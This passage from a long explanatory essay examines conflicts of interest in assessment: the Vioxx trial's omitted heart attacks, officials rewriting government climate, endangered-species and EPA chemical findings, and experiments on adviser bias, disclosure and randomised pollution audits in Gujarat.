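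Several cardiologists and trial specialists told NPR, in hindsight, that the board should have stopped the trial. The board said it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The answer mattered for understanding the drug, but it mattered less to the patients in the trial, who were at greater risk on Vioxx either way. Still, the board had to weigh that risk against fewer stomach bleeds, and Weinblatt pressed Merck for an analysis that the company wanted to put off. His ties to Merck are a reason to doubt his judgement, but they do not show that he would have decided differently if he had owned no shares.

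### The missing heart attacks

*The New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR results in November 2000. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks during the trial, compared with four on naproxen, but the published analysis included only 17 of the 20. In December 2005, the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) wrote in *Expression of Concern* that the omission made some of the article's calculations and conclusions incorrect. They had seen a Merck memorandum, obtained by lawyers for patients suing the company, showing that at least two of the article's authors knew of the missing cases four and a half months before publication. They also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before submitting it.

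With 17 cases counted, patients on Vioxx had 4.25 times the heart attack risk of those on naproxen, and with all 20 they had five times the risk. Both estimates were very uncertain because there were so few heart attacks, and the second was compatible with anything from 1.7 to 20 times the risk. Omitting the three cases had a larger effect on the article's suggestion that the danger was confined to patients whose medical history called for aspirin, which the trial did not allow. Among the other patients, adding the three cases raised the Vioxx count from nine to 12, against four on naproxen. The difference was still not statistically significant, but it no longer looked reassuring.

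The article's wording probably misled readers more than the missing cases did. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the article reported stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but heart attacks as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx. It presented heart attacks as less common on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2, so readers had to invert the figure to learn that Vioxx users had about five times as many. Both 1/4.25 and 1/5 round to 0.2, so including every heart attack would not have changed the article's headline figure.

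The paper suggested that naproxen protected the heart but cited no evidence. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin prevents in trials. A weaker effect could have explained part of the difference.

Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, an author from outside the company, defended the decision in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He argued that researchers must not change a trial's rules later, that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same, and that the deleted table had been empty. His point about the size of the risk is fair. But the trial counted stomach problems, where the results favoured Vioxx, for longer than heart attacks, where they did not. Schnitzer put the gap at about two weeks. The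 journal's estimates of how long patients had taken the drug imply about five weeks, which fits NPR's account better. By NPR's account, the company also proposed the date after the board had seen the heart data, so "fixed in advance" meant only before the final analysis.

By this time almost everyone in the dispute had money or a reputation at stake. According to Berman, the journal had sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck, for at least $697,000. Its editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001 but published their concern only when the lawsuits were under way. They said that until November 2005 they had assumed the authors learned of the cases too late to include them in the article.

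*What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) criticised Merck and the board's chair. A lawyer for the company replied that all four authors had advised the patients' lawyers, and that Harlan Krumholz and his assistants would receive roughly $300,000. Merck's directors commissioned a 20-month inquiry from a law firm, which found that senior managers had acted with integrity. A lawyer uninvolved in the dispute told the Los Angeles Times that such firms are "not paid to be impartial" (*Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*).

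The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received all 20 cases before the article appeared, and it published them in February 2001, the same month its outside advisers met to discuss Vioxx. By Berman's count, seven of the ten invited experts had declared interests in the companies whose products they were assessing. The FDA had allowed them to take part because it judged that their expertise outweighed the conflicts. One of them, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, thought naproxen's protective effect explained at least part of the difference and cautioned against overstating the risk on the label.

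A later trial settled the question by comparing Vioxx with a placebo, which could not protect anyone's heart. Its monitoring board recommended stopping the trial after finding more heart problems among patients taking Vioxx, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). More than 80 million people had taken it by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies that number by the excess risk in the placebo trial to estimate up to 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The true figure is probably much lower, since many people took the drug for far less time than the trial's patients did.

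### Registering the plan before the result

A trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and some will look favourable by luck. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can present a lucky result as the one they were looking for. They can also choose a convenient cut-off point for the data they report. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of celecoxib, a rival to Vioxx, in which researchers reported fewer ulcers after six months although they already had twelve months of data showing no such advantage.

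Trial registration lets anyone compare a published article with the trial's original plan. Researchers enter the trial's purpose, design and main outcomes in a public database, which keeps dated copies of later changes. A 1997 American law created the database ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of treatments for serious diseases, and leading medical journals later made registration a condition of publication. In 2007 Congress required registration for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage, and required many of them to post summary results, whether or not a journal published them.

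In the case of VIGOR, a duty to post results would have helped more than registration alone. Registration might not have exposed the problem, because the trial's main outcome was stomach damage and the paper reported it as planned. Since 2009, posted results have had to include the serious medical problems in each group. Under that rule, readers could have looked up the heart attacks themselves.

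Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease to see whether registration had changed what researchers report. The American government's heart institute funded all the trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 times. All of the later trials had registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

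Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some heart measure other than the main outcome. If researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in about half of the 25 trials, close to the earlier rate.

This makes registration a plausible explanation, but Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that it caused the change. Registration began in 2000, the year that divides the two periods, so comparing them cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. They found that researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials.

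The trials' starting dates weaken the case further. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had begun before 2000, some as early as 1991, and two were published in 2000. Their researchers had probably chosen the main outcomes long before registering them, so closer supervision or stricter trial plans may be part of the explanation. Success rates are also often low among very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such trials, across many fields of medicine, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

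Kaplan and Irvin also warn that their results may not apply to industry-sponsored trials, where a company has the most to gain from changing the plan. Their comparison cannot show how much the 2007 law has restrained such companies.

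## Government assessments rewritten by officials, 2001 to 2025

Registering a trial fixes its plan before anyone has seen the results, but a superior can still rewrite the results afterwards. Government scientists are especially vulnerable to this because the officials above them decide what the agency publishes and often have a policy to defend. These officials can have full authority over a report even if they did none of its science.

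### Climate reports at the White House

Philip Cooney, a lawyer, worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, where his last job was leading the climate team. In 2001 he became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, where he edited government scientists' reports on global warming. The House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007) draws on about 27,000 pages of the council's documents to show what he changed.

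The committee looked most closely at a 2003 plan for federal climate research. Cooney changed "will" to "may" in a draft statement that warming will affect Arctic land. He also replaced "demonstrated" with "indicated" and added "likely" in a statement that climate models had demonstrated a match between past warming and a significant human contribution. The council changed "severe" impacts from abrupt environmental change to "significant (positive or negative)" ones. The committee counted at least 181 edits by Cooney and a colleague that played up scientific uncertainty and at least 113 that played down the human role.

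Rick Piltz, a senior associate in the research programme, testified that the edits together made an already cautious draft sound much less certain. He told the House Oversight Committee that he had left because politics was undermining the programme's credibility. After resigning in March 2005, Piltz gave drafts with Cooney's handwritten changes to *The New York Times*, which published the story that June. Cooney resigned within days, and ExxonMobil hired him.

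Cooney's defence was that he had taken part in a normal inter-agency review, in which departments comment on a document before the government publishes it. He said that the programme's director, James Mahoney, was free to reject his suggestions, and that he had relied on a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences. Such reviews are routine, and the committee found that only some of the 294 edits reached the final plan, including dozens of each type. But Cooney also signed a sheet approving the plan, and he emailed Mahoney asking for assurance that the council's comments were in the final draft. A director who gets such a message from the White House may not feel free to refuse. The committee also found that Cooney had picked out the Academy's statements of uncertainty while deleting or weakening its main conclusions, which is hard to reconcile with his claim to have relied on its report.

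The committee approved its report on a party-line vote, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007). In *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (House Oversight Committee minority, 2007), its Republican members accused the majority of using selective passages to make "grossly exaggerated claims". The count of 294 includes only two kinds of edit, so it cannot show how many edits had the opposite effect. Readers can still judge the edits by comparing the wording before and after.

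The White House insisted on such extreme changes to the climate section of a 2003 report on the American environment that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped the section. The agency avoided publishing something its scientists did not believe, but the public got no climate findings and no sign of a dispute.

### Endangered species

Julie MacDonald, a civil engineer, oversaw the Fish and Wildlife Service as a deputy assistant secretary at the Interior Department. An anonymous complaint that she had bullied staff into changing documents and biological findings prompted the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report On Allegations Against Julie MacDonald*. The inspector general, who works within the department but independently of its managers, found that she had pressured scientists to alter their findings and leaked information to industry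 officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interior Dept. officials may have meddled*.

MacDonald resigned in May 2007, and the department reversed seven rulings that had denied species greater protection. The inspector general then examined nearly two dozen other decisions. In December 2008, he concluded that she had interfered directly with at least 13 of them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Endangered species rulings tainted*, and had indirectly affected at least two more, according to 6abc.

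The Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group to which MacDonald had sent internal documents, saw the matter as only a policy dispute. Its *New Inspector General Report on Julie MacDonald et al* (2008) quotes the inspector general's finding that an "enormous policy void" had let her act as she did. The law leaves some choices to the Interior Secretary, such as whether the cost of protecting an area of habitat is too high. An official who makes that choice openly can be held to account for it, but if she gets the biologists to change their findings instead, the decision looks scientific and nobody has to defend the policy.

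### Hazards in new chemicals

American law requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. EPA scientists called human health assessors then identify how the chemical might harm people. Until 2016 their office fully assessed about 20% of submissions, according to staff testimony in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024). Congress then required a full assessment of every submission within the same 90 days, but the office received no extra staff.

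Assessors often have little or no test data on a new chemical, so they infer its hazards from an analogue, a better-studied chemical with a similar structure. The choice of analogue can decide the result, but the office had no written guidance on how to choose one.

Companies see the agency's tentative conclusions and can dispute them by sending in more information. A typical case went through two or three such rounds. Managers described "intense" pressure to clear a backlog of late cases. One feared that failing to do so would hurt their performance evaluation, and another witness testified that cases with fewer hazards finished sooner. A manager with no ties to the chemical industry could therefore still benefit from removing a hazard from an assessment.

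In June 2021 four assessors complained to the EPA's inspector general through Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers. They alleged in PEER's *EPA Risk Assessments Doctored to Mask Hazards* (2021) that managers deleted evidence of cancer, nerve damage and harm to unborn children from finished assessments, and gave some cases to inexperienced colleagues who would agree to the changes. The Intercept (2021) published their accounts.

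EPA chemist Martin Phillips assessed a cleaning-product ingredient that caused miscarriages and birth defects in rats. The day after he finished, a representative of the manufacturer, who had recently worked in the same EPA division, met with Phillips's supervisor and several colleagues without him. The following day, a new version of the assessment without those findings appeared in the agency's computer system. Phillips protested and got some of the information restored, but the warning about developmental harm never reached the safety data sheet that tells workers about a product's dangers.

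In another case, Phillips calculated that exposure to a chemical would be more than 15,000 times the safe level. Three months later he found a replacement assessment that called the risk slight and manageable with protective gear, which he described as a dust mask. A dust mask typically cuts inhaled exposure about tenfold, so most of the difference between the assessments must have come from other assumptions.

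Sarah Gallagher, another of the four, used PFOA, an industrial chemical linked to cancer and developmental harm, as the analogue for a related compound. She said that after she moved to another office, a former supervisor had a colleague substitute a less toxic analogue, which made the risk look 33 times smaller. William Irwin, a toxicologist, said that a science adviser shouted at him to change an assessment because the company was furious about it. He refused and added a cancer hazard.

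### A dispute over peanut oil

The inspector general later published a separate report on each scientist's complaint, with the names removed. Two of them appear to describe the same chemical, whose assessment passed from one assessor to another. Together they show how a hazard finding can disappear without anyone ordering its author to delete it.

The first assessor classed the chemical as toxic to reproduction, based on a study of a substance the body makes from it. Another possible analogue looked safer in an animal study, but the researchers had given it in peanut oil. The oil and the analogue belonged to the same chemical class, so the assessor thought they would compete for the same enzymes. Less of the analogue would then break down into its toxic product, and the study would understate the danger.

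In January 2020 the office's deputy director sent back an edited draft, calling the original "disappointing" and suggesting that the assessor had picked the most alarming data. The manufacturer objected in February. The EPA Office of Inspector General recounts that a second assessor took over in March, agreed with the first, and defended the finding in a June memorandum to the company. The office's senior science adviser told the company on a July call that it was raising "valid points", and told it in August that the agency would drop the reproductive hazard. The final assessment, in February 2021, relied on the peanut-oil study and listed neither reproductive nor developmental harm.

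The adviser testified that he simply disagreed about whether the oil could hide the toxicity. He may have been right, and managers generally thought these assessors were too cautious. But he gave his answer to the company first, and the second assessor was still objecting shortly before the agency finished the document. Neither the adviser nor the deputy director was in the assessors' chain of command, and neither formally ordered any changes. The office had no procedure for recording or resolving such disagreements, so drafts went back and forth until somebody gave way or a manager took over.

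### Drafts and comments as an audit trail

The EPA Office of Inspector General traced one assessment through its saved drafts. The assessor's first draft, in May 2020, identified a developmental hazard, and the June draft kept it and explained why reassuring studies deserved little weight. In August the manufacturer telephoned a senior official. That month managers also left comments in the margin, and one asked in capital letters why anyone would use "THIS POOR STUDY". The assessor kept the hazard data in a September draft, but managers worked on the assessment for months afterward, and the final version relied on a study that the assessor had rejected.

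A version history of this kind shows who changed a conclusion and what was happening at the time, but not who was right about the science. The managers in this case preferred tests on the chemical itself to inferences from a related chemical, and the margin comment, though bad-tempered, records that argument.

Other edits are harder to defend. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Identities of Three EPA Officials Who Downplayed Chemical Hazards* (2022) reproduces a marked-up assessment of a paint containing a solvent that has been shown to cause cancer. The original listed the health hazards. A version that the whistleblowers attributed to the deputy director strikes out the list and says that the "EPA did not identify a hazard". An EPA scientist had identified several, so the new sentence was wrong about the agency's own work, whether or not the scientist's findings were correct. The EPA's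 press office said the deputy director could not comment during the investigation.

PEER and the EPA disagree about whether the agency kept all the versions. PEER's *EPA Illegally Destroying Internal Records* (2021) alleges that editing routinely overwrote earlier drafts and comments. In *Press Reports of Alteration of Federal Records*, the EPA's own records officer, Ellis (2021), notified the National Archives and promised to look into it. The agency then reported that it had kept every draft of the three assessments in question and found no evidence that anyone had altered them. Brewer (2022), the government's chief records officer, closed the case based on that answer.

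The EPA's investigation of itself answered a narrow question. The agency's inspector general later described conclusions that changed from one draft to the next, which can happen even when every draft is preserved. In 2023 the inspector general's office also found that the new-chemicals programme had not complied with record-keeping and quality-assurance requirements. American audit firms, by contrast, have had to record disagreements with their specialists, and how they resolved them, since the reforms that followed Enron.

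### What the inspector general upheld

After a fifth scientist also complained, the EPA Office of Inspector General issued five reports in September 2024. It concluded that managers had retaliated against three of the five scientists for expressing differing scientific opinions, which violated the agency's scientific-integrity policy. In one of those cases, the retaliation also violated the Whistleblower Protection Act.

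The investigators applied a two-step test. They first asked whether the manager knew of the scientist's dissent and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to connect the two. If so, the agency had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the dissent. Many complaints failed at one step or the other.

| Scientist's case | Claims | Upheld | What the inspector general upheld |
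|---|---|---|---|
| Report 24-N-0061 | 7 | 2 | A lower rating for work on new chemicals, and a transfer |
| Report 24-N-0062 | 8 | 0 | Nothing, although six claims passed the first step |
| Report 24-N-0063 | 6 | 2 | A lower performance evaluation, and a withheld award |
| Report 24-N-0064 | 3 | 0 | Nothing, although one claim passed the first step |

Some of the strongest evidence came from what managers themselves wrote. In the first case in the table, the supervisor's evaluation of the assessor serves as an example, because in it the supervisor blamed delays on "differences of opinion". A draft organisation chart from May 2020 had placed the assessor in the new-chemicals division. The senior science adviser emailed his "concern" the next day, and a later chart put the assessor elsewhere. The supervisor replied that they had judged the assessor on deadlines, not dissent, and that the agency's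 guidance on handling dissent came out too late to help. The manager held responsible for the transfer denied wanting to retaliate and said more senior managers had made the final decision.

In the third case, the assessor had refused to record harm to a foetus as harm to the mother, much as Gallagher described in public. Staff at a meeting agreed with the assessor, so the hazard stayed in the assessment. The science adviser still wrote that colleagues should let the assessor write it up and "build the record of" the assessor's performance. The supervisor later told the EPA Office of Inspector General that they did not think their own superiors would support a higher rating for the assessor. The supervisor could not produce records of late work by the assessor that was unrelated to scientific disagreements. However, the assessor's move to other duties did not count as retaliation, and the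 assessor had earlier asked for a change.

Saved comments could also help defend a manager. The second peanut-oil assessor said the agency had withheld a promotion because of the dispute. In edits to the June memorandum, the supervisor had asked for better grammar, clearer sentences and more references, and had suggested ways to strengthen the argument for keeping the hazard. The inspector general rejected the retaliation claim but recorded that management had later removed the hazard.

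ProPublica noted that the reports dealt only with retaliation and left the scientific allegations for later. The reports establish that some scientists suffered retaliation for disagreeing and that managers replaced some of their conclusions, but not that the replacements were wrong or that workers were harmed as a result.

The scientists had also lost their anonymity. The day after PEER sent its complaint to the agency, an official responsible for scientific integrity forwarded it, with the complainants' names still in it, to everyone it mentioned. She wrote in her covering email that the four were entitled to whistleblower protection. Japanese officials had made the same mistake with Kei Sugaoka two decades earlier.

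### Scientific-integrity policies

Federal agencies wrote scientific-integrity policies after the Cooney and MacDonald affairs, and the EPA adopted its own in 2012. These policies forbid officials to suppress or distort findings, and the stronger ones also protect scientists.

Authors can see changes to work that carries their name or relies on their research, and can ask for corrections. The same right was at stake in 2026, when companies edited outside evaluators' AI reports. With this right, Phillips would have learned of the new version of his assessment before it became official. He could not have prevented the change, because a right to object does not necessarily include a veto. There are good reasons to withhold a veto, since assessors make mistakes too and someone has to make the final decision.

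Scientists can also record their dissent so that the decision-maker knows about it. The EPA issued guidance on this in October 2020, after most of the disputes over new chemicals had begun. The guidance covers disagreements about data, interpretations and conclusions but not about policy, a distinction that was unclear in MacDonald's case. Recording a dissent helps only if the decision-maker reads it, and outsiders may never see it.

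The third protection is an appeal to someone outside the dispute. The peanut-oil case badly needed one, because without it the people under pressure to finish settled the argument. But appeals take time, and an office that already misses its 90-day deadline will be tempted to blame anyone who appeals for the delay.

All of these protections depended on the policies that contained them. The whistleblower law protects staff who disclose wrongdoing, but a scientist's disagreement with a colleague's choice of analogue is not a disclosure of wrongdoing. The EPA's policy extended the law's protection to such disagreements, and the inspector general declined to assess whether the agency had the power to do that. Two of the three successful complaints relied on the policy alone.

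The EPA responded to the whistleblowers by creating two internal councils on science policy. After the 2024 reports, it also announced new training for managers. Its leaders blamed political pressure under the first Trump administration, but PEER said managers were still altering assessments in 2021, under President Biden.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the EPA's inspector general, Sean O'Donnell, along with more than a dozen others. That May he signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directing agencies to return to the integrity policies they had on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office. The EPA's 2012 policy and its guidance on dissent predate that day, so the order did not in itself abolish them. The order calls for transparency, unbiased peer review and science free of conflicts of interest, but it puts a senior appointee chosen by the agency's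 head in charge of handling violations. A scientist with a complaint about a political appointee, as Cooney and MacDonald both were, would now have to take it to another political appointee.

Phillips told ProPublica in 2024 that he feared changes to the civil service would let the government fire him and replace him with someone who was not a scientist. In February 2026 the government's personnel office completed a rule allowing the president to move career staff who influence policy into a category with much weaker protection against dismissal. The rule will affect chemical assessors only if the president moves their jobs into that category.

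## Experiments on conflicted reporters and on the remedies, 2005 to 2020

Researchers can test on a small scale how much a conflict of interest changes people's judgement. They give comparable people different interests, ask them all the same question and compare the answers. They can also search large sets of records for people whose interests differed. They cannot measure the effect in the cases described so far, because nobody can rerun the Vioxx trial, for example, with a board chair who owned no Merck shares.

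### Taking a side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five short cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company in each case had hired them to audit it, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in 100.

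The cases were imaginary, and no auditor's pay depended on the answers. But these auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, whose conviction over Enron was also recent, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Both facts probably made them stricter than usual. When the researchers asked for the auditors' own figures rather than a yes or no, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

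A second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each of them. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers commented openly on their clients' valuations, then privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and advisers whose private figures came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. The private valuations averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers.

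Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some hoped for more business from the client. These arrangements made no clear difference to the private valuations, although with only 56 advisers the study could easily have missed a difference. Advisers on a flat fee had nothing to gain from a biased private figure, so working for one side seems to have been enough to bias them. The advisers also underestimated the effect. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

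In a third experiment, with another 112 people and flat fees for every adviser, the advisers' private estimates averaged $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Getting to know the client made no clear difference. The advisers could also bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of the advisers, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

Moore and colleagues conclude that criminal penalties, such as those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, have little effect on people who believe their own biased figures. The evidence that advisers sincerely believed their figures is good but not conclusive. The reward was only three dollars, nobody risked punishment for fraud, and, to look consistent, some advisers may have repeated in private what they had said in public. The researchers reply that professionals would feel the pressure to look consistent even more strongly. An analyst who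 has spent weeks defending a draft in meetings faces much the same pressure.

### Working for a future employer

Experimenters cannot offer participants careers, so studies of how the prospect of a job affects judgment rely on employment records. Credit analysts at rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and many later join companies they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. They found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but found no evidence that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings.

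The contrast makes it unlikely that these analysts were just generally lenient. Market measures of the companies' credit quality indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative, so the analysts had not simply recognised good companies early. They may still have sincerely admired the companies they rated highly and then applied to join. The result also assumes that the other agencies' ratings were a fair guide to what an unbiased analyst would have said. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires American rating agencies to disclose such moves and review the analyst's earlier work.

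Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for the same behaviour at the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant a patent and how much it covers. According to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, the data included more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left for patent law firms. Those examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

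Each claim in a patent application describes something the inventor wants to protect. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that examiners struck out 1.42 fewer claims when the application came from their future employer, although some estimates of this kind shrink once extreme values are capped. Later patents cited the affected patents less often, which suggests that the firms had not simply submitted better inventions. The leniency also weakened in recessions, when firms hire fewer examiners. A lasting fondness for a firm should not vary with the job market, so this is the best evidence in the study that the prospect of a job affected decisions, although examiners were not randomly assigned to future employers.

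The prospect of a job can also improve someone's work. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied Moody's analysts who rated securities built from pools of loans. Her summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Job Rating Game* (2019), describes 245 analysts and 24,406 ratings issued between 2000 and 2009. Later, 27% of the analysts joined a prestigious investment bank that brought such securities to market. Banks hired the more accurate analysts more often, and analysts became more accurate when their chances of a bank job rose. Kempf found this increase in accuracy using two separate sources of variation in those chances.

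Kempf's data come from one agency in a decade when rating agencies badly misjudged many mortgage securities, so an analyst could be more accurate than colleagues and still be too generous. But her result need not contradict the other two, because employers hire for different reasons. A bank that wants someone who can value securities learns something useful from an accurate record, while a company whose own debt is being rated benefits immediately from a generous rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes from research on American government that whether such moves are desirable varies by agency. Banning assessors from all later jobs in an industry would remove the good incentive along with the bad one, whereas a waiting period before joining a company they have assessed targets the cases where the studies found harm.

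### Telling people about the conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is inexpensive and that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with six jars of coins and found that it could make advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

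The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The rest, called estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, but two groups earned more when the estimators guessed high. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

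The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The advisers also gave the experimenters their own best estimates and earned money for accuracy. Their advice exceeded those estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by more than $7 when it was disclosed. Estimators who were warned of the conflict would have had to subtract about $4 more from the advice to do as well as those who were not. Cain and colleagues found that people generally do not discount such advice enough.

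They offer two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both in later experiments.

The coin-jar study is limited by its choice of advisers, who were anonymous students with no licence or reputation to lose. The analysis also left out two suggestions, of one cent and $4,000, both from the same adviser in the disclosure group. Dropping them was reasonable, since the $4,000 suggestion alone would have outweighed all the others.

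Readers may fail to correct for a bias even when they are warned of its direction. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Before answering, each student saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

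Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments in which people could trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more obliged to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. Readers of a published report never meet its author, so this pressure probably matters more in a meeting, where a colleague who has just mentioned owning shares is waiting for an answer.

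### Refusing the conflict

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2013) let some advisers avoid a conflict of interest, which advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not do. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. Advisers with a conflict earned up to $10 if the other person guessed far too high, and those without one earned $5 if the guess was accurate. Advisers had no choice between these payment schemes in the first experiment (97 pairs of people), but could choose in the second (101 pairs) and third (248 pairs).

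| Experiment | Advisers who accepted the conflict: kept secret | Advisers who accepted the conflict: disclosed | Average overstatement: kept secret | Average overstatement: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, no choice | All | All | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Second, free choice | 63% | 33% | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Third, free choice | 39% | 16% | 57 dots | 23 dots |

The first experiment repeated the coin-jar result with a different task. In the other two experiments, a duty to disclose improved advice because it led many advisers to refuse the conflict. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons. In the third experiment, another group could choose whether to disclose. About 24% of them accepted the conflict, and every adviser who refused it chose to say so.

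Disclosure barely changed the advice of advisers who kept their conflict. In the third experiment, they overstated the number of dots by about 146 when they had to disclose and 144 when they did not. Almost all of the benefit came from advisers who changed their incentives. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review, similarly concludes that the effect of disclosure depends critically on how it changes advisers' behaviour, and not only on how readers interpret it.

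Later experiments have produced mixed results on how reliably people will give up a conflict. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used coin jars but let clients choose advisers by reputation. Advisers showed little self-serving bias until the researchers introduced disclosure, after which they gave biased advice that clients found hard to detect. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, the overwhelming majority took it. Clients neither avoided those advisers nor discounted their advice more than other advice, so advisers gained nothing by refusing a conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, by contrast, people trusted advisers more after learning that the advisers had refused the conflict.

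In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the custom was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) found in six experiments with 1,766 people that disclosure can damage trust even in good advice. An honest tester who declares shares may therefore lose credibility.

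Some researchers think that feedback, penalties and professional norms would prevent the worst effects outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments in which disclosure works often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Sincere bias is much harder for a reader to correct. The evidence supports disclosure mainly for conflicts that people can give up, such as a consulting contract that a trial monitor can turn down to avoid declaring it, rather than for unavoidable ones such as the salary of a company's own tester.

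### Changing who pays the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a more drastic remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit, but each chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and waste water. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, far less than the roughly 40,000 rupees it cost to audit a textile plant properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

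With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers selected 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
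3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

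Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some factories under the old rules. Auditors at those factories had reported only 7% of readings for particulates, a mixture of dust and soot, above the legal limit, but the repeat measurements put 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a factory would appear to comply but not be so clean as to raise suspicion.

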